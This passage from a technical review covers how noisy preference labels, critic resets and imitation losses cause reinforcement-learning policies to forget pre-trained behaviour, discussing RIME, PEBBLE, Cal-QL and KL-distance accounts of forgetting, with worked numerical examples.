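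At the end of exploration, the critic and the reward model both reflect the same goal, so RIME can keep the critic along with the policy. The first preference labels then adjust a reward model that the critic already fits. The reward model still has to change from rewarding novelty to rewarding walking, but neither network starts from random values.

The remedy uses a trained reward model and also keeps the existing critic instead of resetting it, but Cheng and colleagues don't test these two changes separately. One run with the old critic and an untrained reward model, and another with a new critic and a warm-started reward model, would show which change matters. Without those runs, an improvement could come simply from the critic no longer starting at random, and label noise may not be involved.

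### How the filter finds wrong labels

RIME's filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. While the reward model is still learning general patterns, a label that contradicts its prediction is more likely than other labels to be wrong. The filter measures how strongly they disagree using the KL divergence between the label and the prediction. For a label that names a winner, this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to that winner.

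Cheng and colleagues derive a threshold from the largest divergence, $\rho$, among the labels the filter accepted in the previous update. Suppose $\rho = 0.2$. If the accepted labels are correct, the reward model gives every true winner a probability of at least $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. A reversed label would pick the losing clip, which the model gives a probability of at most 18%, so its divergence would be at least 1.71. RIME adds an allowance for unfamiliar clips, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and the reward model may be wrong about new movements. The allowance is the standard deviation of the divergences times a multiplier that falls from 3 to 1 during training.

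If the standard deviation were 0.5, for example, the threshold would start at 3.21 and fall to 2.21. A label has a divergence of 2.30 when the reward model gives the clip labelled as preferred a 10% chance of winning, so the filter would accept that label early on and discard it later. If the divergence exceeds about 6.9, which means the reward model gave the preferred clip less than one chance in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

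The procedure is circular because the reward model is used to select the labels it is trained on. If its initial estimate of good walking is wrong, it can discard correct labels and become less accurate. A test with fixed thresholds suggests how much damage this can do. On the walker with 30% errors, a strict threshold of 0.5 throughout training gave a return of 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE with no filter. The best fixed threshold gave 468, and RIME's changing threshold gave 741. The warm start's second purpose is to give the filter a better initial reward model.

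Even RIME's full procedure has limits. With 40% of the labels wrong, ten times as many labels raised the walker's return only from 498 to 555. With 45% wrong, they raised it from 164 to 313, which Cheng and colleagues still count as failure. If the errors averaged out, the extra labels should have helped more. The circular filter may be part of the reason, though the experiment doesn't test its effect separately.

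### What the warm start contributes

The full RIME method performed better than PEBBLE with reversed labels on most of the tasks Cheng and colleagues tested. Across five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each, RIME averaged 838 on a walking task and PEBBLE averaged 692. With a robot arm pressing a button, RIME succeeded 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%. On a running task, the two scored about the same, at 602 and 605.

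Cheng and colleagues removed RIME's parts one at a time to isolate the effect of each. The table gives the walker's average return and the button task's success rate in percent, with standard deviations across five runs. "Discarding" and "reversing" are the filter's two actions.

| Version | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
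| Warm start only | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Filter only | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Warm start and reversing | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
| Warm start and discarding | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
| Full RIME | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

If noise worsens forgetting and the warm start prevents it, the warm start should help more at a 30% error rate than at 10%. The next table shows the warm start's contribution with and without the filter. The numbers after ± are standard errors, calculated here from the reported standard deviations, assuming the runs were independent.

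| Gain from the warm start | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 72 ± 69 | 52 ± 95 | −0.4 ± 7.1 | 3.8 ± 9.5 |
| With the filter | 221 ± 89 | 284 ± 105 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 15.3 ± 17.1 |

For the walker without the filter, the gain from the warm start is slightly smaller at the higher error rate. With the filter, it is 63 points larger, but the standard error of that difference is about 138. The button task is no better as a test, because the filter alone achieved 97.2% at the lower error rate, leaving almost no room for improvement. Five runs are too few to show that the warm start matters more when labels are noisier.

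At 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues also doubled the number of labels, from 500 to 1,000 for the walker and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the robot arm. They report that the warm start matters most when labels are scarce, so the extra labels could have reduced its benefit at 30% and hidden a real effect of noise. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and settling it would require runs with equal numbers of labels.

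A clearer pattern in the walker's results is that the warm start helps much more with the filter than without it. At 10% errors, the filter alone did slightly worse than plain PEBBLE, while the filter with the warm start did best. This fits the warm start's second purpose, improving the filter's early decisions. Protecting the pre-trained policy should help even without the filter, but the warm start's gain there is too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern is only suggestive, since the gains with and without the filter differ by less than two standard errors at both error rates.

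Despite the reset, a policy trained with a label filter but no warm start came close to matching RIME on two tasks. Cheng and colleagues combined PEBBLE with adaptive denoising training, an existing filter that discards the labels the reward model fits worst, up to 30% of them. At 30% errors, this version reached a return of 295 on the four-legged robot, compared with 301 for RIME and 125 for PEBBLE alone. Its success rate on the button task was 74.1%, compared with 80.0% for RIME and 22.0% for PEBBLE alone. It fell further behind RIME on the walker (572 compared with 741) and on a hammering task (37.6% compared with 58.5%). Neither method undid all the damage from noise, since PEBBLE's four-legged robot had reached 620 with an error-free teacher.

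### Labels from people without expertise

All these errors came from a program that reversed labels at random. To test whether RIME also works with human mistakes, Cheng and colleagues used the five students mentioned earlier, whose labels so often disagreed with the experts' reward function for backflips. The students judged clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and knew the goal but received no other guidance. Each student labelled 100 pairs of clips for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE, ten at a time. The two methods ran separately, but the researchers shuffled their clips together so that the students didn't know which method they were judging.

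Although nearly 40% of the students' labels were wrong, RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, RIME's walker scored only about half of the 959 it scored with perfect labels, even though it had ten times as many labels as Hopper. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the students' errors may have done less harm than random ones, as with the vision-language model that mostly confused similar images.

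Some of the disagreements may not have been errors. A reward function written by experts can also score behaviour wrongly. Lee and colleagues found that a walker trained on one achieved the maximum score while using only one leg. It learned to use both from two hundred labels given by a person. The students may likewise have seen something in a backflip that the formula did not measure.

The human experiment measured success at backflips under naturally noisy labels. It included no group with accurate labels and no test of what the robot could do before, so it supports RIME as a practical method but doesn't test RIME's explanation of forgetting.

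### Later work on filters and resets

In 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME on errors that depend on the content of clips and reported that methods with no filter outperformed it in most of those settings. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite with random flips, where RIME's walker averaged 838, compared with 211 for SURF and 584 for RUNE, neither of which has a filter. Li and colleagues trained the reward model during exploration, as RIME does, so their result mainly concerns the filter and neither confirms nor refutes the claim about forgetting.

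Other researchers treat resetting the critic as a remedy. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo et al. address the problem that a reward model can fit the earliest labels too closely and make the critic's estimates too high. Their method resets both networks during training and uses the critic's outputs to decide when. They report better results than existing methods on walking and manipulation tasks. The method also changes which clips the teacher compares, so we can't credit the improvement to the resets alone, but the results show that a policy can still perform well at the end of training after its critic is reset. This suggests that a reset could even help with noisy labels if the old critic had learned from many wrong ones.

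Noise can also undo learning when there is no critic. In *CANDERE-COACH*, a policy for balancing a pole on a cart learned directly from a teacher's feedback. When Li and colleagues limited the amount of noisy feedback, the policy began to unlearn the task, as did another policy that was learning to land a simulated spacecraft. Both policies had started at random, so they lost skill gained earlier in the same training, not pre-trained behaviour. A biased critic may be one way that noisy feedback leads to lost skill, but these results suggest that it isn't necessary.

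## Pre-trained behaviour lost even when the rewards are correct

Cheng and colleagues give no baseline with correct labels for the drop in their walking robot's performance, but in other studies many pre-trained policies lost useful behaviour even when fine-tuned on correct rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues found that a simulated robot arm that had already mastered half of a task learned the whole task no faster than one that started from scratch.

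Noise makes forgetting worse only if it adds to the loss of pre-trained behaviour that already occurs with correct rewards. The experiments suggest several causes of this loss, and noise could affect each one differently. None of the experiments deliberately corrupted the rewards, so any effect of noise on them is an inference.

### An untrained critic misdirects the policy

Uchendu and colleagues, in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a policy to a medium level of performance, then continued training it with a new critic that had random weights. Performance fell, and they attribute the drop to the untrained critic's poor signal. PEBBLE also starts a new critic when exploration ends, but its goal changes at the same time.

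A random critic does harm because its estimates differ between actions for no meaningful reason. Following these estimates can worsen a well-trained policy more than it can improve it.

A policy can lose pre-trained behaviour quickly. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) started with a simulated robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to pick up a red cube and place it on a green one. After 100 updates with a random critic, the arm still grasped the red cube but no longer placed it precisely. After 200, the arm struggled even to grasp the cube. The evidence is a video of the arm at each stage, not a success rate over many attempts.

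The arm earned a reward only for completing the task. Once it stopped succeeding, the critic had no rewards from which to learn which actions were good, so an initial drop in success could become permanent. Task length matters for the same reason. In another task, turning a tap, every fine-tuning method failed completely. Yuan and colleagues then let the original policy perform the first part of each attempt and fine-tuned only the rest. The success rate improved significantly when the original policy performed the first 100 steps, and reached 100% when it performed the first 120. An untrained critic therefore does much less harm when the policy being fine-tuned starts close enough to success to find it again.

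Warming up the critic by training it before updating the policy didn't solve the problem here. The algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also rewards the policy for varied actions and automatically adjusts the weight of that bonus. The weight grew out of control during the warm-up. Fixing the weight for the first 200,000 steps kept training stable in only three of six runs, and fixing it throughout gave worse results than no warm-up.

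Wrong rewards could make the harmful period longer, though they can't make the first few updates worse, because a random critic has not yet learned from any rewards. Suppose the critic rates the worse of two actions 1 point above the better one, while correct rewards put the better one 1 point ahead. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the critic's estimate and the average reward, the critic ranks the actions correctly after 7 updates. With 30% of yes-or-no rewards flipped, the better action is only 0.4 points ahead on average, so the critic takes 12 updates and the policy moves in the wrong direction for five more updates. This calculation ignores random variation in the rewards, which could lengthen the period further.

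Yuan and colleagues' own solution never changes the original policy. A second, small network adds a correction to each action, with its size limited to 0.03 for stacking cubes and 0.2 or 0.3 for the other tasks with the same type of policy. At first the robot mostly acts without the correction, and training gradually increases how often it is used. The method brought most tasks close to perfect success. The limit should also cap the damage from wrong rewards, since even a very bad correction can change each action only slightly.

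### A critic that underestimates familiar actions

Starting with a trained critic can also cause a drop in performance. Many policies first learn from a fixed set of recorded data, which contains no information about actions that nobody tried. A critic may overestimate the value of such actions, so conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the algorithms in the kitchen experiment described earlier, lowers its estimates for actions the data don't support. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this can leave the estimates far below the returns the policy achieves.

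Suppose a familiar action succeeds 90% of the time but the critic estimates its value at 0.3. During fine-tuning, the robot tries another action that succeeds half the time, and the critic learns that it is worth about 0.5. The new action is worse but has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it. The policy recovers only after the critic raises its estimate for the familiar action.

Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began and recovered while the critic's estimates rose to a realistic scale. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

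Their method, Cal-QL, stops lowering the estimates once they reach the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. If $Q$ is the critic for policy $\pi$ and $V^\mu$ is the true value of the reference policy $\mu$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \ge V^\mu(s)$$

If the reference policy in the example succeeds 60% of the time, the familiar action's estimate has to rise from 0.3 to about 0.6. The action worth 0.5 then no longer looks better, though one worth 0.7 still would. The condition therefore limits how far the policy's performance can fall, but doesn't rule out a fall. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

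Cal-QL was less reliable when Zhou and colleagues removed the recorded data during fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, the policy encounters combinations of situations and actions that the data didn't cover, and a conservative critic gives these very low values. Each update uses the estimate for the next step, so the low values also lower the estimates for the steps that led there. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the critic recovers, the policy may have lost its original behaviour.

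One remedy is to collect 5,000 steps of experience with the pre-trained policy before any updates, then train the policy and value networks with a standard algorithm that doesn't deliberately lower value estimates. On a real robot arm that inserts a peg, this raised success from 13 of 20 attempts to all 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of them spent collecting experience. In simulated tasks, performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly. The policy stayed close to its original behaviour in situations that arose during fine-tuning but changed more in others, so recovery on the task doesn't show that the policy kept everything it had learned.

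Flipped rewards could make the misranking worse, because the old critic learned its scale from correct rewards. With correct rewards, a new action that succeeds only 20% of the time averages 0.2, which is below the familiar action's estimate of 0.3. With 30% of rewards flipped, it averages 0.38 and looks better than the familiar action. Flips add the same constant to every action's average reward, which normally leaves the ranking unchanged, but here only the new action's estimate includes it. The effect should be temporary, since the familiar action's estimate would rise to 0.66 once the critic had relearned its value under the same flips. False negatives might prolong the downward spiral by lowering the estimates further. Neither Nakamoto and colleagues' diagnostic experiment nor Zhou and colleagues' experiments tested these effects.

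### Skills that fade before the policy reaches them

A policy can lose a skill simply because fine-tuning doesn't use it for a while. The same weights produce behaviour in every situation, so updates that improve the early part of a task also change behaviour in later parts that the policy isn't yet reaching. Wołczyk and colleagues showed this in 2024 with two video games and the robot arm.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained a policy from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. Throughout fine-tuning, they tested it separately in Room 7. Its success there fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. That success began to improve when the policy reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

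A robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and then push another object around a wall. Before fine-tuning, it could already do the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success at the last stage was zero, although the policy still gave some of the right actions a high probability. After 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. The arm eventually learned a different solution to the stage rather than recovering the old skill.

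A small weakness can have the same effect, as happened in NetHack, a game of exploring a dungeon with many levels. The policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points, but unlike that program it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning therefore gave it little practice on deeper levels, and its performance declined and did not recover. Some skills also faded because they brought no immediate reward. For example, solving the game's block-pushing puzzles gives the player valuable equipment only later, so the policy turned to strategies that brought rewards sooner.

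Wołczyk and colleagues compared four ways of retaining the original behaviour.

| Method | How it works | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Penalises departures from the original policy in situations saved from pre-training | Second best | Best | Best, with 80% success on all four stages |
| Kickstarting | Applies the same penalty in situations the current policy reaches | Best, with over 10,000 points | Failed | Failed |
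| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that mattered in pre-training | Declined after some training | Learned faster than plain fine-tuning | Third best |
| Episodic memory | Mixes pre-training experience into the new data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Second best |

Kickstarting raised the best score for a neural network in NetHack from 5,000 points to over 10,000. It worked because the original policy was a reasonable guide almost everywhere in the game. It failed in the other two tasks because it held the policy to its original behaviour in the early stages, which pre-training had not covered. Behavioural cloning constrained the policy only in situations from pre-training, so the policy could still learn the early stages. It also preserved puzzle-solving better in NetHack because its saved examples included the puzzles from the start.

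None of these methods protected the critic, so a policy can keep its old skills even if its critic changes freely. Three of them take their targets from the original policy or its weights, not from the new rewards, so errors in those rewards can't corrupt the targets, though large errors could still outweigh the penalty. When the original policy is poor, the methods also preserve its mistakes.

Noise could slow early progress and so leave late skills unused for longer. If a 30% flip rate reduced the expected update to 40% of its clean size, the Montezuma policy might need 50 million steps to reach Room 7 instead of 20 million. However, smaller updates should also disturb the late skills less at each step, and the two effects could cancel out. If they did, noise would add to forgetting mainly by moving the weights randomly or by rewarding behaviour that keeps the policy in the early stages.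 Wołczyk and colleagues found that forgetting grew worse as the early part of a task became larger, but they lengthened the task and did not make the rewards noisy.

### Whether to keep the pre-trained critic

Researchers still disagree about what to do with the critic when fine-tuning begins. Zhou and colleagues kept it and updated it with new experience. This sped up learning in mazes, where the recorded data covered many situations, but gave no extra benefit in some other tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that a critic pre-trained only on successful demonstrations helped little, which they attribute to the lack of failures in the data.

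*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) presents a method that starts from the pre-trained policy alone, though it offers no advantage when that policy is very weak. Two papers from summer 2026 argue more broadly against keeping the pre-trained critic. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and randomly initialised critics on six robot tasks, with the same pre-trained policy each time. The pre-trained critic gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes slowed learning. Their explanation is that it estimates how well the original policy will do after each action, whereas fine-tuning needs estimates for an improved policy. The two critics ranked actions differently even when the original policy succeeded almost every time.

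In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion but gave a different reason. They argue that recorded data contain many failures, so a critic trained on such data for a long time becomes too pessimistic. They pre-trained only the policy, then trained a new critic briefly on the same data before fine-tuning. On one puzzle task, this raised an algorithm's final success rate from less than 40% to about 70%. In most other comparisons, the improvement was smaller or absent.

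These results seem to contradict the cube-stacking result, in which an untrained critic ruined the robot's policy within 200 updates. The results may differ because the critic could change some policies more freely than others. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the critic chose among actions proposed by the original policy and slightly edited versions of them, while the original policy continued to learn only by imitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues mostly used algorithms that also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The cube-stacking policy had no such protection. Even with perfect rewards, the damage a random critic does may therefore range from none to disastrous, depending on the algorithm.

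Another approach uses measured performance to limit the policy's freedom as it learns. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) adapts Uchendu and colleagues' method, in which a fixed copy of the original policy begins each attempt and the learning policy takes over partway through. A tolerance sets how much performance may drop. A small tolerance worked best when the original policy was nearly optimal, but setting it too low prevented improvement. If the performance measure used the same noisy rewards as training, measurement errors could trigger the handover at the wrong time.

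Noise could also change whether it is better to keep the old critic or train a new one. If the old critic learned from correct rewards, keeping it should help more as the new rewards become less reliable, because a new critic would need longer to learn the same information. Discarding the old critic could help if it learned from wrong rewards. Dong and colleagues and Li, Zhang and colleagues compared critics under the tasks' own rewards, so their main comparisons don't show which choice is better in either case.

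### When imitation erases the original policy

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, October 2026) identified a cause of forgetting that begins with the imitation loss rather than the critic. Many algorithms include this loss, which trains the policy to imitate its data. During pre-training, it keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the developer discards the recorded data but keeps the loss, the policy starts imitating its own recent actions instead.

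Those actions cover only a small part of what the original policy could do. Imitating them narrows the policy's behaviour, which then narrows its next batch of experience. Islam and colleagues measured the loss directly by testing how well the policy could still reproduce actions from pre-training data it was no longer training on. Its error rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. Its actions also became less varied, and the critic became worse at telling successful behaviour from unsuccessful.

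The solution was to freeze the part of the policy trained by imitation. In one algorithm, IFQL, this frozen model proposes several actions, and the critic, which keeps learning, picks the one with the highest estimate. The next table shows how IFQL's success rate after a million steps of fine-tuning varied with when the imitation loss stopped.

| Imitation loss stopped | Moving two cubes | Simulated ant playing football |
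|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 steps with the original policy first prevented it, but freezing gave better results. Freezing worked only with a model that could represent several good actions in the same situation. When Islam and colleagues used a simpler model that spreads its choices around a single action, performance collapsed even without the imitation loss.

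Some of the tests used datasets labelled "noisy", but the label referred to low-quality behaviour in the pre-training data, not incorrect rewards. The effect of noisy rewards is hard to predict because the imitation loss doesn't use rewards. With IFQL, noisy rewards would influence the policy through the critic's choices among the proposed actions. If the errors made those choices vary at random, the recent data would stay about as varied as the original behaviour, and imitation might erase less. If the critic consistently favoured the same wrong action, imitation would narrow the policy around that action. A frozen model would keep the original actions available in both cases, but the critic might still choose badly among them.

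### Separating a critic reset from label noise

Even when the rewards are correct, fine-tuning can cause anything from a brief drop in return to a complete collapse, depending on the critic, the task and the algorithm. An experiment needs four groups to separate the effect of PEBBLE's new critic from that of wrong labels. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the return might drop in each group.

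| | Correct labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic kept | 50 | 80 |
| New random critic | 200 | 350 |

In this example, resetting the critic adds 150 points to the drop when every label is correct and 270 when labels are wrong. Noise adds 30 points with the old critic and 150 with the new one. Together, the two problems add 120 points more than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if noise keeps a new critic unreliable for longer. A researcher who tested only wrong labels could blame noise for all 270 points, and one who tested only the new critic could conclude that noise always adds 150.

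To avoid also changing the goal, the experimenters could follow Uchendu and colleagues by training a policy and critic on one task until the policy is moderately good. They would then continue training on the same task with either the old critic or a new one, and with either correct or partly flipped rewards, while testing the original skills separately.

They would also need many runs. The 120 points come from comparing four averages, and the random error in each adds to the uncertainty. If the drops varied between runs with a standard deviation of 150, similar to that of the final returns of Cheng and colleagues' walker, five runs per group would give a standard error of about 134 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 40 would take about 56 runs per group.

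## Distance from the starting policy as a predictor of forgetting

GRPO has no critic, so forgetting in language models trained with it needs another explanation. In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a prominent one, that a policy forgets more the further it moves from its starting point. This implies that independent flips should reduce forgetting, but the Llama model that Cai and colleagues trained on noisy rewards forgot more. Either noise moved that model further than the simple calculation predicts, or distance doesn't fully determine forgetting.

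### The digit experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting regardless of the training algorithm. This measure is practical because developers can compute it without data from old tasks.

Training large models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the researchers tested the claim on a small three-layer network. They first trained it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing, using 500 images for each task. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing.

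Because each digit has several correct labels, networks can reach perfect accuracy at very different distances from the starting policy. One version of SFT taught the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another assigned even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 results across different learning rates and checkpoints.

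When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to errors in estimating accuracy and KL divergence.

A correlation alone wouldn't show that distance matters, so they also changed the distance directly. For each image, they calculated the label probabilities closest to the starting network's own that included only correct labels. For example, if the network labeled an image of a 4 as 4 with 50% probability, as 0 with 30% and as an odd digit with 20%, the closest correct probabilities would be 62.5% for 4 and 37.5% for 0. SFT on labels drawn from these "oracle" probabilities preserved more accuracy on clothing images than reinforcement learning did.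 SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The trade-off therefore depended more on the outputs the network learned than on the training algorithm.

Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the digit task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting policy's outputs | 0.96 |
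| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned policy's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Size of weight changes, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of changes in internal activations, by two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

They also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, many weights stayed the same only because a low-precision number format rounded small updates away. With a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and the models performed identically.

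Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain why a large shift on the new task damages old skills. All their runs used correct rewards or correct labels, so the curve may not hold for noisy feedback.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Their theoretical argument starts with filtering. Suppose a model answers a question many times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Filtering removes wrong answers but keeps the relative frequencies of the right ones. With $r$ as the yes-or-no reward, the filtered distribution is

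$$q^* = \arg\min_q \; \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] = 1$$

Filtering the starting policy's answers to keep only the right ones gives the distribution closest to that policy among all distributions that contain only right answers. Shenfeld and colleagues show that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, can be treated as repeated filtering. Each round filters the current policy's answers and then fits the policy to what remains. Under certain conditions, training converges to the policy nearest the starting one that always earns the reward.

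The theorem assumes that the set of policies the network can represent has a particular mathematical form and includes a perfect policy, and that each fit is exact or has errors that shrink quickly enough. Neural networks' policy sets generally don't have that form, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting in the digit task. The theorem's version averages over the new policy's answers, while the predictor averages over the starting policy's. The predictor becomes infinite if the new policy never gives an answer that the starting policy sometimes gave, as would happen if training completely eliminated the policy's mistakes. The mismatch may matter little in practice, because trained networks never reach a probability of exactly zero and the two directions predicted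 forgetting almost equally well.

A more serious limitation for noisy feedback is that the theorem assumes the yes-or-no reward is correct. If a checker always accepts a certain wrong answer, the theorem still applies, but to policies that satisfy the checker, and those policies may give the wrong answer. If the checker flips its verdicts at random, no policy earns the reward every time, so training has no perfect policy to converge to.

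### Filtering with a noisy checker

The filtering argument can still show what noise does on average. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. One round of filtering with a perfect checker raises this to 100% and moves the policy by $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, where distance is averaged over the new policy's answers, as in the theorem. If the checker flips 20% of its verdicts, it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 32% of all answers, and accepted wrong ones 12%. So 73% of the accepted answers are right, and the policy moves only 0.22 nats.

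Each further round multiplies the odds of a right answer by four:

| Rounds of noisy filtering | Right answers | Distance from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.88 |

Noisy filtering approaches the same policy as clean filtering, but more slowly. The policy is the same because independent flips affect all correct answers equally and so preserve their relative frequencies. At equal accuracy, the policy is also equally far from its start whether the checker is noisy or not, as it was under the KL-penalised objective. This calculation covers only the average effect, not the random drift from training on a limited sample.

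Checker errors that depend on an answer's content change which policy training ends at. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct fractions, 20% are correct decimals, and the rest are wrong. Suppose also that the checker has the acceptance rates from Cai and colleagues' simulation, which are 95% for right answers in standard formats (here, fractions), 55% for right answers in riskier formats (here, decimals) and 20% for wrong answers. Repeated filtering eventually leaves only the correct fractions. Every answer is then right, as it would be with a perfect checker, but the policy has moved 1.61 nats from its starting point, compared with 0.92 under the perfect checker. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no difference, but the distance account predicts more forgetting with the noisy checker.

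Filtering with a noisy judge can also make the policy converge on wrong answers. Suppose the judge in the earlier example, which accepts 67% of wrong answers with a stock opening phrase and 60% of right answers, also accepts 10% of other wrong answers. If these three kinds initially make up 10%, 40% and 50% of the model's answers, accuracy rises from 40% to 74% after two rounds, because filtering removes most of the ordinary mistakes. Accuracy then declines, falling below 50% in the thirteenth round and eventually approaching zero, when the policy has moved about 2.3 nats from its starting point. Stopping after two rounds would have avoided most of the damage, but a developer who measured progress with the same judge would see its approval rate keep rising.

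### Other explanations for why reinforcement learning forgets less

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but they attribute this to how each method treats modes, or separate clusters of behaviour. SFT trains the policy to cover everything in the training data. Reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on outputs that the policy already produces and that earn a reward. Their finding may seem surprising, because a mode-seeking policy that moves quickly to a new mode could abandon an old one.

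Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each mode was a bell curve, one representing old knowledge and the other the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning did forget more. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new mode, overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 with reinforcement learning and 0.64 with SFT. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the second to the new task and largely left the first alone, while SFT reduced overlap with old knowledge by 0.12. They argue that language models are more like the second case.

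Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new target was far from both curves. This suggests that feedback with content-dependent errors could cause forgetting too, by rewarding behaviour far from anything useful the policy already does. Independent flips shouldn't, because they change how much weight each answer gets but not which answers the policy produces.

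Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method without GRPO's advantage calculation, to see which part of GRPO prevents forgetting. On an arithmetic game, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and its average score on other tasks rose slightly with both. With SFT, it gained 25.5 points on the game but lost 36.4 on the other tasks. REINFORCE may have forgotten little partly because it learned little, but that can't explain why GRPO, which learned the most, also forgot little.

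They credit on-policy data. SFT on answers the model generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained only on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing. This method resembles the repeated filtering in the theorem, and it also depends on the checker being right.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. After SFT, its accuracy on each task was on average 10.4 points below its best on that task, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, was 47.5% before training, 30.6% after SFT and 48.3% after GRPO. But it fell to 35.4% with ReMax, another on-policy method, so on-policy training doesn't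 always protect general knowledge.

Lai and colleagues have changed their explanation. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they argued that the variance of the rewards limits how strongly updates affect old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted them as also crediting negative examples, meaning updates that make wrong answers less likely. To test that idea, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that trained only on correct answers, and both preserved old skills well. SimPO, which uses negative examples but not on-policy data, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

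In the main text of the current version, from June 2026, Lai and colleagues now credit selective updates rather than reward variance or negative examples. When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, whereas SFT keeps pushing it towards the given answer. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

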